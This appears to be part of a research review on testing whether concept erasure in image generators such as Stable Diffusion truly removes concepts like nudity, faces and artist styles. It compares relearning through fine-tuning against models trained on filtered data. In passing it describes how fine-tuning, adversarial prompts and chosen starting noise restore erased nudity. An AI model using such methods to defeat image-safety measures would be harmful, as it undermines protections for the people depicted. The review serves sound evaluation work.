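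A difference this small is easy to miss. If the tester checked the model only every 50 steps, savings in this example could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. Checking every ten steps would narrow that range a lot, though runs would still vary randomly.

A tester can measure the upper limit on savings without erasing anything. The original model can already generate the celebrity's face, so the tester teaches it that face under a rare token, counts the steps, and does the same with strangers' faces. If the original model needs 150 steps for celebrities and 200 for strangers, the limit is 0.25, so an erased model with savings of 0.2 is close to it, although 0.2 sounds low. If the original model learns celebrities no faster than strangers, a tester can't use relearning speed to tell whether an erased model kept a face, at least with those photographs and settings.

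A tester could also look for details that the training photographs don't show. Ruiz and colleagues trained a model on four frontal photographs of a cat, and it could then draw the cat from behind, above and below. It must have filled in those views from what it had learned about other cats. A model trained only on frontal photographs of a stranger would similarly have to fill in the profile, but a model that had kept a celebrity's face might get the profile right. If its profiles of erased celebrities matched real photographs more closely than its profiles of strangers did, and the frontal views were equally good, that would be evidence of retention even if the model learned both groups in the same number of steps.

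## Image models trained on filtered data

Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't have learned a Pokémon invented after it was trained. There is no similar guarantee for broad concepts such as nudity or violence. To get a model that never learned one of these, developers have to decide which pictures to remove from the training data, then train from scratch on the rest.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (*No Safe Dose*, 2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. Even when the data contained no pictures that their filter recognised as unsafe, the model produced unsafe images for about one test prompt in six, and fine-tuning it on only safe pictures raised that rate. Harmless fine-tuning also makes erased models less safe, but the result from filtered data weakens the argument that they must therefore have kept the erased concept.

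### Deciding which pictures to leave out

When Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD, they noted that a model may learn nudity from a "large and unknown subset" of its training data. Creţu and colleagues make the problem precise. They define a concept $c$ by a yes-or-no property and a function $L_c(x)$ that is true when image $x$ shows it. To filter a set of concepts $C'$ from a dataset $D$ of images $x$ and captions $t$, a developer removes every pair whose image shows any of them:

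$$D_{\text{filtered}} = D \setminus \{(x,t) \in D : L_c(x) = \text{True for some } c \in C'\}$$

A model trained on the filtered data is a never-trained model for the concepts that were filtered out. The definition works only if the developer can choose $C'$ sensibly and compute $L_c$ reliably, and both are difficult for nudity.

A filter for explicit photographs would leave swimwear, marble statues and anatomical drawings in the data. Creţu and colleagues point out that removing the unwanted concept alone may not be enough, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. The developers of one early generator instead removed all pictures of people, and then couldn't get the model to draw people. Such a model would probably learn nudity slowly, but partly because it would have to learn human bodies first.

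The choice of filter can change a savings score as much as the erasure does. Suppose an erased model relearns nudity in 100 steps, a model trained on images of clothed people but no explicit photographs needs 150, and a model trained without any images of people needs 400. Savings is 0.33 relative to the first baseline and 0.75 relative to the second. The first baseline is fairer, but no natural line separates nudity from the things it resembles.

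Detection also introduces errors. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of people under 18, a concept with a much clearer definition than nudity. The best method found 94% of these pictures, so millions would remain in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data also had more trouble drawing related concepts, such as playgrounds.

### Unsafe outputs from safe training data

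Friedrich and colleagues trained four versions of PRX, a flow-matching model with 1.2 billion parameters. They collected 7.94 million training pictures, all made by other image generators, and the safety classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. They removed the flagged pictures for one model, kept them for another, and repeated some of them to raise their share to 5% and 9.6% for two more. Everything else about the training stayed the same.

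They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 designed to produce unsafe images, with 1,000 for each of nine categories. LlavaGuard classified the results. These are percentages of all 10,000 images:

| Unsafe share of training pictures | All unsafe outputs | Sexual content | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 2.39 | 2.71 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 3.20 | 4.54 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 3.70 | 5.06 |
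| 9.6% | 26.4 | 3.88 | 5.07 |

With harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so nearly all of the difference between models comes from the other prompts. The effect also levels off quickly. Raising the share of unsafe training pictures from 0 to 1.2% adds 4 points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% adds less than 1.

Nudity and sexual content depended more consistently on the training data than the other categories did, but the 0% model still produced more than half as much nudity as the 9.6% model. The percentages in the table look low because only a tenth of the prompts asked for nudity. A slightly earlier version of the 0% model produced an unsafe image for 154 of the nudity prompts in a sample of 4,000 prompts, which should include about 400 for nudity.

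One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training pictures. At least two of three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the pictures it had passed. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the unsafe outputs, but in their experiment, adding 1.2% unsafe pictures raised unsafe outputs by 4 points, so the missed pictures could matter. They also trained a model using only pictures that all four classifiers had passed, and 13.6% of its outputs were still unsafe, which is stronger evidence for their view. Some of the drop from 16.6% may be chance, since the averages for five training runs of the 0% model ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. Synthetic training pictures weren't the cause either, because a model trained on 1.5 million real web photographs that had passed LlavaGuard produced 23.1% unsafe outputs.

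Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model probably combines harmless parts. For example, a model that has learned red paint, kitchen knives and people lying on the floor could assemble them into a violent scene. Their evidence is indirect. When they replaced the text encoder with SafeCLIP, which was trained to ignore unsafe meanings, unsafe outputs fell to 9.6%. Removing an "unsafe" direction from the original encoder's vectors made no clear difference. The image-generating network is therefore the likely source of the unsafe outputs, but they did not test whether removing a harmless part, such as pictures of knives, makes the model safer.

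Classifier errors could also account for part of the 16.6%. After 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the 0% model's images as unsafe, about twice the final rate, and almost the same share of the 1.2% model's images. A partly trained model is unlikely to be better at depicting unsafe subjects than the finished one, so LlavaGuard was probably flagging malformed pictures. The other three classifiers also flagged some of the finished 0% model's images, at rates of 9.2%, 9.2% and 19.3%.

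### Fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures

Friedrich and colleagues next fine-tuned their models on Alchemist, a set of 3,350 attractive pictures with captions, of which 3,097 were still available online. All four classifiers had labelled the whole set safe. The fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps with 256 pictures per step, which is about 1,650 passes through the set. Every model became less safe:

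| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs before (%) | After (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 16.6 | 25.3 | 8.7 |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| 8 million | 5% | 25.5 | 29.9 | 4.4 |
| 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4 | 32.2 | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5 | 29.3 | 7.8 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2 | 30.2 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5 | 33.1 | 9.6 |

Among the models trained on about 8 million pictures, the 0% model's score rose the most. Only the model trained on 100,000 pictures had a larger rise. This ranking is less certain than the rise itself, because the 0% model's starting score varied widely between training runs.

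Fine-tuning on safe pictures raised the 0% model by 8.7 points, nearly 90% of the 9.8-point gap between it and the 9.6% model. The 0% model's training data had never included the pictures that LlavaGuard flagged, so it had no lost behaviour to recover. But if it had been an erased version of the 9.6% model, a tester might have concluded from the same result that the erasure had failed and most of the lost behaviour had come back.

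Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on attractive pictures makes a model more capable and its images more realistic, so it also follows unsafe prompts more convincingly. Consistent with this, the model trained on real photographs was less safe than the one trained on synthetic pictures. Alchemist also consists of real images, so fine-tuning on it may have made the 0% model less safe too.

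The rise could instead come from damage. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the 20,000 steps with the SafeCLIP model, its pictures broke down into artefacts that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe, so they compared the two text encoders after only 1,000 steps, or about 83 passes. The 0% model with the original encoder rose from 15.8% to 24.5%, again by 8.7 points, and the SafeCLIP model rose from 9.2% to 18.6%. The effect therefore does not require extreme overtraining. Looking at the images would help show whether they had become more realistic or more distorted. Neither change would require knowledge left over from unsafe training pictures.

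### How erased models differ from filtered ones

Nudity returned in four of Gao and colleagues' six erased models after harmless fine-tuning, so the ability to draw it must already have been in the weights. *No Safe Dose* shows that such an ability may not come from training on the concept. A model that has learned bodies and skin separately might combine them more readily after fine-tuning. A rise in nudity after harmless fine-tuning therefore does not by itself prove that an erased model retained the concept.

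The two cases still differ in ways that make retention more likely for some erased models. Harmless fine-tuning can disturb the artificial responses that an erasure method trained into a model. A filtered model was never trained to give such responses, so its rise must have another cause.

The rises also differ in size. Unsafe outputs from the 0% model increased by about half, while nudity in Gao and colleagues' SDD model became about 13 times as common, mostly within 50 steps. Friedrich and colleagues' shorter run took 1,000 steps, each using 256 pictures. A general improvement in realism seems unlikely to explain such a large change in the SDD model in so few steps, although the models, prompts and classifiers differed too much to subtract one rise from the other.

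*No Safe Dose* also reports the fine-tuning results only for all nine unsafe categories combined. Violence or weapons might account for most of the 8.7 points, with little change in nudity. Even a large rise in nudity would provide little evidence about narrower concepts. A model can't assemble a particular person's face from general knowledge of noses and eyes without information about how to combine them. The return of erased celebrities' faces in the experiments of Suriyakumar and colleagues is therefore still good evidence that the models had retained those faces.

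Friedrich and colleagues have released their models to researchers, which makes a much better comparison possible. Someone could erase nudity from the 9.6% model, then fine-tune it and the 0% model on the same safe pictures. Both models have the same architecture and text encoder and were trained for the same number of steps. If nudity rose equally in both, the result would give no reason to think that the erased model had retained anything extra. A larger rise in the erased model would suggest retention, but the test would need many images because nudity differs by only 2.4 points between the two models before erasure.

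### Stable Diffusion 2 as a comparison model

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best-known image generator trained on data filtered for nudity. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, its developers trained it from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. They removed explicit material with a classifier, using a strict threshold of 0.1 on its "unsafe" score, which runs from 0 to 1. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason and argued that an open model should not contain both children and sexual content. He was worried that a model could combine the two, and this ability to combine concepts also makes it hard to define what counts as a model never trained on a concept.

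The filter also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company fine-tuned the model on less strictly filtered data. The model card in Microsoft Azure's *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1* lists a threshold of 0.98 for the last 155,000 steps, which would exclude only pictures that the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe. Version 2.0 is therefore closer than version 2.1 to a model never trained on unsafe pictures.

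Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 can both still generate nudity. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796, version 2.0 produced 417, and version 1.4 after erasure with ESD produced 134. Some of these images may not show nudity, since the detector also counts feet and armpits. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) reports a similar test of version 2.1 with separate counts for each body part. Detections of female breasts fell from 295 with version 1.4 to 154 with version 2.1, but detections of armpits fell only from 214 to 191. Applying ESD to version 1.4 reduced these counts to 26 and 60.

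If the aim of erasure is to make a model behave as if it had never trained on nudity, a filtered model shows roughly what success would look like. Papers on erasure often treat it instead as a competing method that performed badly. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025), for instance, cites nudity in version 2.1's outputs as a sign of "incomplete erasure". ESD's lower count suggests that it suppresses nudity by steering the model away from it, and it may or may not also remove the concept. A perfect filter might have produced a lower count than version 2.0's, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

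A savings score can't be calculated if the never-trained model already meets the threshold before fine-tuning. Exposed body parts appeared in 8.9% of version 2.0's images and 2.8% of the ESD model's. With a threshold of 5%, version 2.0 would reach it after zero steps, and the savings formula would divide by zero. Tests of broad concepts therefore need a threshold well above the never-trained model's initial rate.

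No published study appears to have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 and an erased model on the same images. Suriyakumar and colleagues included version 2.1 in their experiments, but their test of unsafe content covered self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, not nudity. Such a comparison would be imperfect because version 2.0 differs from version 1.4 in its text encoder and much of its training data.

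On Civitai, a website for sharing modified image generators, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexually explicit models based on Stable Diffusion 1, but only 186 based on Stable Diffusion 2. Filtering may have made the concept harder to teach. However, many users disliked the new version for other reasons and may never have tried. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this, mentioning changes in architecture and community preferences. The counts also don't measure how many training steps anyone needed.

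### A model trained only on photographs

Paintings are another broad concept, and researchers have come close to building a model never trained on them. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 9.11 million photographs, after removing pictures whose captions mentioned art and using CLIP to remove others that looked like art. They inspected 10,000 of the remaining pictures by hand and found no paintings, though 71 pictures contained other artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. Because they checked only a sample, the full dataset could still contain up to about 2,700 paintings.

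The researchers also trained the autoencoder and U-Net from scratch, since existing ones had learned from art. They used BERT as the text encoder because it learned only from text, whereas CLIP also learned from pictures and may encode what a painting looks like. Stable Diffusion 2.0 lacks this precaution because it uses a version of CLIP. Training took 11,432 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed. A well-funded laboratory can therefore afford to train a model that has never seen a broad concept, if it accepts a smaller dataset.

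Ren and colleagues then taught the model the styles of 17 artists, using a LoRA and 9 to 50 paintings for each. They did the same with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had probably trained on more than 191 million artworks. When both models restyled existing pictures, people judged their imitations about equally good. In a separate test with new pictures, 76.2% of participants preferred the photograph-trained model's imitations to what Stable Diffusion produced from the artist's name alone.

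This is the closest available comparison for the experiments that restored Van Gogh's style after erasure. It measures the final quality of the imitations but not the number of training steps, so it can't be used to calculate a savings score. But if a model that had seen almost no art can learn a painter's style from a few dozen pictures, the return of that style in an erased model doesn't show that the style survived erasure.

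StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture during generation without changing the model's weights, did separate the two models. On a scale of similarity to the artist's work, its images scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photograph-trained model. Stable Diffusion's earlier training on art made a large difference when the weights stayed fixed, but little difference after both models were fine-tuned on the paintings. A method like StyleAligned may therefore be a better test than fine-tuning of whether an erased model has kept a style.

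## How relearning varies with the concept, the images and the test settings

Liu and Zhang restored ten erased objects to an average score of 47.0% in 500 training steps. Zheng and Yeh restored the same ten objects to 45.5% in at most 60 steps. Both groups had erased the objects with ESD, so the concepts can't explain why Liu and Zhang used more than eight times as many steps. The two tests used different images and fine-tuned the models differently. Liu and Zhang also measured only at step 500, so their models may have passed 45% long before then. Step counts from different studies are therefore poor evidence about which concepts are easy to relearn.

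### The tests side by side

The table covers tests that trained a model on pictures of the concept itself and have published scores from before and after that training. "Pictures seen" is the number of training steps times the batch size, so a repeated picture counts each time. Where a paper gives no batch size, the number of steps is the minimum number of pictures seen.

| Test | Concept | Erasure method | Pictures supplied | Steps | Pictures seen | Source of pictures | Score before → after (%) | Never-trained model tested |
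|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang | Ten objects | ESD | Small set, size not given | 500 | 500 or more | Reference pictures | 0.5 → 47.0 | No |
| Liu and Zhang | Ten objects | UCE | Small set, size not given | 500 | 500 or more | Reference pictures | 11.2 → 58.3 | No |
| Zheng and Yeh | Ten objects | ESD | 20 per object | Up to 60 | 60 | Original model | 1.3 → 45.5 | No |
| Polowczyk and colleagues | Parachute | ESD | 6, expanded to 33 | 500 | 500 | Partly redrawn by the erased model | 6 → 82 | No |
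| Polowczyk and colleagues | Nudity | ESD | 6, expanded to 33 | 500 | 500 | Partly redrawn by the erased model | 20.4 → 68.3 | No |
| Polowczyk and colleagues | Van Gogh's style | ESD | 6, expanded to 33 | 500 | 500 | Partly redrawn by the erased model | 16 → 28 | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Nudity | ESD-f-3 | Not given | 300 | 300 or more | FLUX.1 | 6.3 → 55.6 | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Nudity | ESD-u-1 | Not given | 300 | 300 or more | FLUX.1 | 6.3 → 34.5 | No |
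| Li, Liu and colleagues | Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | Original model | 10 → 81.5–98.5 | No |
| Creţu and colleagues | Sprigatito | None | 200 | Not given | Not given | Web search | 0 → 87 | Yes |

No row includes both an erased and a never-trained model, so none gives a savings score. The number of pictures used for relearning doesn't predict how well a model scores on the concept afterward. Sixty pictures restored the ten objects to 45.5%, while 500 raised Van Gogh's style only from 16% to 28%.

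### Objects, nudity and style in one study

Polowczyk and colleagues tested several kinds of concept with the same LoRA and the same number of steps, which makes their results easier to compare. They calculate a knowledge recovery score, the share of the lost performance that fine-tuning brings back:

$$\text{KRS} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{original score} - \text{score before}}$$

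They publish this score for nudity and the objects. The values in the Van Gogh column come from applying the same formula to their style results. All values are percentages.

| Erasure method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | Nudity | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 92 | 75 | 48 | 42 | 29 |
| SPM | 65 | 75 | 21 | 58 | 11 |
| ESD | 81 | 72 | 49 | 60 | 14 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4 | 18 | 8 | 18 | 0 |

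Van Gogh's style recovered least with all four methods, but the low scores in the table probably reflect the test more than the style. Li, Liu and colleagues used different pictures and a more lenient detector, and found that a style was easier to restore than an object. By the same formula, their ESD model recovered at least 79% of the style and their SPM model at least 65%, in a fifth of the steps.

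The three objects also differ a lot from one another. With ESD, the garbage truck recovered 49% and the parachute 81%, with nudity in between. Part of this gap may come from how the images are scored. Polowczyk and colleagues point out that a garbage truck has to be drawn accurately, or the classifier will label it an ordinary truck or a car. A parachute has fewer similar objects it could be mistaken for.

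Gao and colleagues also tested two cartoon characters, SpongeBob and Snoopy, and two more painters, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan. They used ESD-u-1 to erase each from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. All four returned after 100 steps of fine-tuning, but they show only sample pictures, so these results can't be ranked against the others.

### What a model can rebuild from parts

There is still good reason to expect relearning to vary with the kind of concept. An erased model keeps many harmless things that resemble the concept, and some concepts can be rebuilt from little else. Developers want the model to keep these things. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), for example, checks that a model with violence erased can still draw ketchup and strawberry jam.

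Gao and colleagues say that knowledge of skin and bodies, the parts that make up nudity, makes nudity easier to relearn, but they did not test this on an ordinary erased model. They measured how closely the gradients for nudity and for related pictures aligned during meta-unlearning. The alignment decreased on average, with large fluctuations. This shows that the defence works roughly as designed, but not how much knowledge of skin speeds up relearning. Friedrich and colleagues' result is closer to a test, since their model produced nudity after training on filtered data.

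Polowczyk and colleagues tried to separate recall from new learning by showing the model only half of the concept. They trained the LoRA on pictures of unclothed men, then generated 100 pictures of women. In the ESD model, detections of female breasts rose from 39 to 158, the same count as in the original model. Training on women and testing on men raised detections of male breasts from 22 to 117, compared with 90 in the original model.

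This is better evidence of retention than most of the tests in the table, because the training pictures didn't show what came back. It isn't conclusive, because a model never trained on the erased concept might also produce it by combining bare skin with what it had learned about clothed women. The detector also makes mistakes. It reported female breasts 37 times in the original model's pictures of men.

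A style may take even less training to relearn than nudity does, since a model whose knowledge of Van Gogh's style has been erased can still draw thick paint, swirls and strong blues. The closest thing to a test of this is Ren and colleagues' model, which was trained on photographs and imitated painters about as well as Stable Diffusion did.

General parts probably help least with relearning a face, because a likeness depends on how the features fit together. Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrity experiment relies on this assumption as evidence of retention, but nobody appears to have tested it directly, or tested the equivalent idea for objects such as churches.

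If the explanation is right, familiar parts lower the upper limit on savings, just as a few good photographs do for faces. Suppose a model needs $b$ steps to connect a name to a concept and $W$ to learn to draw it with no useful parts, and familiar parts supply a share $p$ of the drawing. The limit is then

$$\text{highest possible savings} = \frac{(1-p)W}{b + (1-p)W}$$

With made-up values of $b = 100$ and $W = 400$, savings can reach 0.75 if parts supply a quarter of the concept, but only 0.29 if they supply nine tenths, even though the erased model lost nothing. A savings score of 0.25 could therefore mean something quite different for a face than for a style.

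### How many training images it takes to imitate a concept

In related work, Verma and colleagues measured how many pictures of a person or an artist's work a model needs in its original training data before it can imitate them. They call this number the imitation threshold.

They collected four sets of 400 names each: classical artists, modern artists, politicians and celebrities. To count the training pictures for each name, they searched the captions and used a recognition network to discard pictures that didn't show the person or style. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a name were kept. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name, using five prompts with 200 random seeds each, and measured how closely these resembled the real ones. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and used a change-detection algorithm to find the first point where similarity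 jumps.

| Model | Classical artists | Modern artists | Politicians | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 | 198 | 234 | 364 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 | 369 | 527 |

An art expert who rated pictures in 20 styles agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases. For faces, 15 volunteers agreed with it in 82.5% of cases. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the paper, extends the method to four models and three training datasets and gives a threshold range of 200 to 700 images. The first version gave 200 to 600, although three of its thresholds were below 200.

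Styles have lower thresholds than faces in both rows, as expected if a model can assemble a style from familiar parts. But in the older models, the thresholds for the two sets of faces, politicians and celebrities, differ by 130 images, while those for politicians and modern artists differ by only 36. Verma and colleagues suggest that politicians are easier because about twice as many of their pictures show them alone. Cacee Cobb, one of the celebrities, appears in 706 training pictures but alone in only six, and the model imitates her badly.

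These thresholds can't be compared with the number of pictures in a relearning test. It would be wrong to argue that 20 pictures of an erased celebrity are too few to teach the face, since the threshold is 364, and that the model must therefore have remembered it. The two numbers measure different things:

- The threshold counts different pictures, scattered among more than two billion others. Fine-tuning repeats a few pictures with nothing in between, so the model has little chance to forget them.
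- During its original training, the model had to learn what faces and paintings look like at the same time as it learned individual people and artists. A model in a relearning test already knows this.
- The pictures in a relearning test usually show the concept clearly. Web pictures often show several people, or have captions that don't match.
- The threshold comes from comparing different people after training has finished. It doesn't measure how quickly the model learned any of them.

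Verma and colleagues themselves distinguish their question from DreamBooth's and leave thresholds for fine-tuning to later work.

Van Gogh is an unusual test case because the training data contains about 213,000 pictures of his work, roughly 1,900 times the threshold for classical artists. A living painter who wants a style erased may have only a few hundred pictures in the data. A model might retain less of such a style after erasure, or it might have learned so little of it that relearning differs little from learning it for the first time. Tests on Van Gogh can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers should also erase and restore the styles of artists just above the threshold.

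### Changing the number of pictures

More pictures don't always bring back more of the concept. Polowczyk and colleagues repeated their ESD nudity test with two, six and twelve starting pictures, in the only published experiment of this kind on an erased model that the studies here include:

| Starting pictures | Nudity after LoRA (%) | FID after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.05 | 31.9 |
| 6 | 68.31 | 22.6 |
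| 12 | 66.95 | 22.1 |

The model trained on the fewest pictures generated the most nudity but had the worst image quality. Overfitting is a likely reason. A model trained on variations of only two pictures may draw an unclothed person whatever the prompt. This would increase the nudity detected but worsen FID, which is measured on images generated from everyday captions. The model's pictures also matched those captions less well.

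The experiment may have varied more than the number of starting pictures. The usual six pictures form three pairs and expand to 33 training pictures, or 11 per pair. If every pair always produces 11, then 500 steps use each training picture about 45 times with two starting pictures, 15 times with six and 8 times with twelve. Polowczyk and colleagues don't say whether they instead kept the expanded set at 33. The percentages are also consistent with different numbers of test images: 98 out of 118 for two pictures, 97 out of 142 for six, and 79 out of 118 for twelve. The fairest comparison is therefore between two and twelve pictures, and that difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

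The variety of the training data can matter as much as the amount. After 300 steps on Gao and colleagues' five-prompt set, UCE looked much more resistant to relearning than SDD (36.62% against 54.23%), but on their single-prompt set it looked slightly less resistant (57.75% against 53.52%). RECE was more consistent, with the lowest score of the six methods on both sets at all four measurements.

### Where the pictures come from

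Testers can get pictures of the erased concept from the original model, the web or another image generator, depending partly on what the developers released. The original Stable Diffusion is public, so anyone can use it to generate thousands of pictures of a concept that has been erased from a copy. If a company publishes only the erased version, testers have to find pictures elsewhere. This is easy for Van Gogh's paintings but harder for a private person, who may appear in only a handful of photographs.

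Pictures generated by the original model could push an erased model's weights back towards their old values. They may therefore help an erased model more than a never-trained one, which would increase savings. Web photographs avoid this problem, but the model has to adapt to their appearance as well as learn the concept. None of the tests in the table compares picture sources while keeping the number of pictures and the training settings the same.

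Gao and colleagues trained their meta-unlearned models on pictures from Stable Diffusion and tested them on pictures from FLUX.1. Meta-unlearning still slowed relearning, so its effect doesn't depend entirely on the style of one generator's pictures.

Polowczyk and colleagues provide a small measurement of the effect of the image source, because their erased models partly redraw the training pictures. When the ESD-erased model redrew them from noisier latents, which keep less of the original, nudity returned in 58.47% of test images. It returned in 62.71% with somewhat less noise and in 68.31% with their usual setting. The trend makes sense if a model that has to fill in more of a picture leaves out more of the concept. But the first two scores differ by only five images, and the third again seems to come from the larger set of test images.

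### Settings that change the result

The learning rate is the least studied of the main settings. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Liu and Zhang report fine-tuning at several learning rates. The best evidence comes from Tran and Woo's classifiers, which kept mostly the same ranking at a lower rate, although the gaps between them shrank. Rankings of image generators may not be as stable.

The choice of which layers to train has clearer effects. With the scrambled name, Creţu and colleagues' model drew Sprigatito in glasses reliably only after they trained the text encoder as well as the U-Net. Nobody has published a ranking of erasure methods both with and without text-encoder training. The difference could matter most for AdvUnlearn.

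Fine-tuning changes some parts of the U-Net more than others. Li, Xiong and colleagues first fine-tuned the original model on unrelated concepts and ranked its attention heads by how little their outputs changed. They then fine-tuned models erased with several methods. Afterward, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. A test that trains or measures only some heads could therefore make an erased model look more or less like the original.

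Prompt wording matters little when every prompt names the concept plainly. Verma and colleagues used five such prompts for each person, including "X's face portrait", and the similarity scores had a variance of about 0.0003. This is a standard deviation of less than 0.02, which is small compared with the best-known people's scores of 0.5. Adversarial prompts can change which relearning method restores more of the concept. In the gun experiment by Li, Xiong and colleagues, DreamBooth brought back more guns than LoRA with ordinary prompts but fewer with adversarial ones.

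The choice of detector can change both the size and the direction of an effect. Gao and colleagues scored the ESD-f-3 model with their nudity detector, Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and a CLIP-based detector that gives each picture a harmfulness score. After 100 steps on the five-prompt set, meta-unlearning lowered the nudity score by 30 points but the safety checker's score by only 15. After 300 steps, the model trained on the single-prompt set scored higher than the one trained on the five-prompt set with the nudity detector (59.86 against 55.63), but lower with the CLIP-based detector (41.00 against 49.86). The safety checker and the CLIP-based detector detect unsafe content in general, so they may be responding to something other than nudity.

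Changing which body parts are counted can have little effect on measured relearning. In a test on FLUX.1, Polowczyk and colleagues counted 56 exposed body parts after ESD, 99 after the LoRA and 110 in the original model. Of the 43 extra detections after the LoRA, 28 were armpits. Without armpits, feet and bellies, the counts are 20, 31 and 35. The restored model reaches about 90% of the original count with or without those categories. Polowczyk and colleagues used a detector confidence threshold of 0.45 throughout, so these counts don't show the effect of a higher one. A different confidence threshold could change which erased model crosses a relearning threshold first.

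Random seeds affect both training and testing. In Leghettas and Püschel's three runs of the same relearning test, the number of memorised images that returned ranged from 1 to 8. During testing, the seed sets the noise each picture starts from. Li, Liu and colleagues show that this starting noise can bring back an erased concept with the prompt and the weights unchanged, although they searched for such noise instead of drawing it at random. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* includes results for its own erasure method under different seeds. The main relearning tables of Gao and colleagues and Polowczyk and colleagues give one score per model with no measure of spread, so small differences in rank may not recur in a second run.

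A shared test would remove many of these differences. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides one for ordinary erasure. Its software runs twelve methods, almost all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, through the same nine measurements and records every setting. The measurements cover suppression, adversarial prompts, image quality and how well a model keeps other concepts, but none involves fine-tuning. Because the software accepts any saved model, researchers could fine-tune each erased model and one never trained on the concept on the same pictures, save copies every ten steps and score them all the same way.
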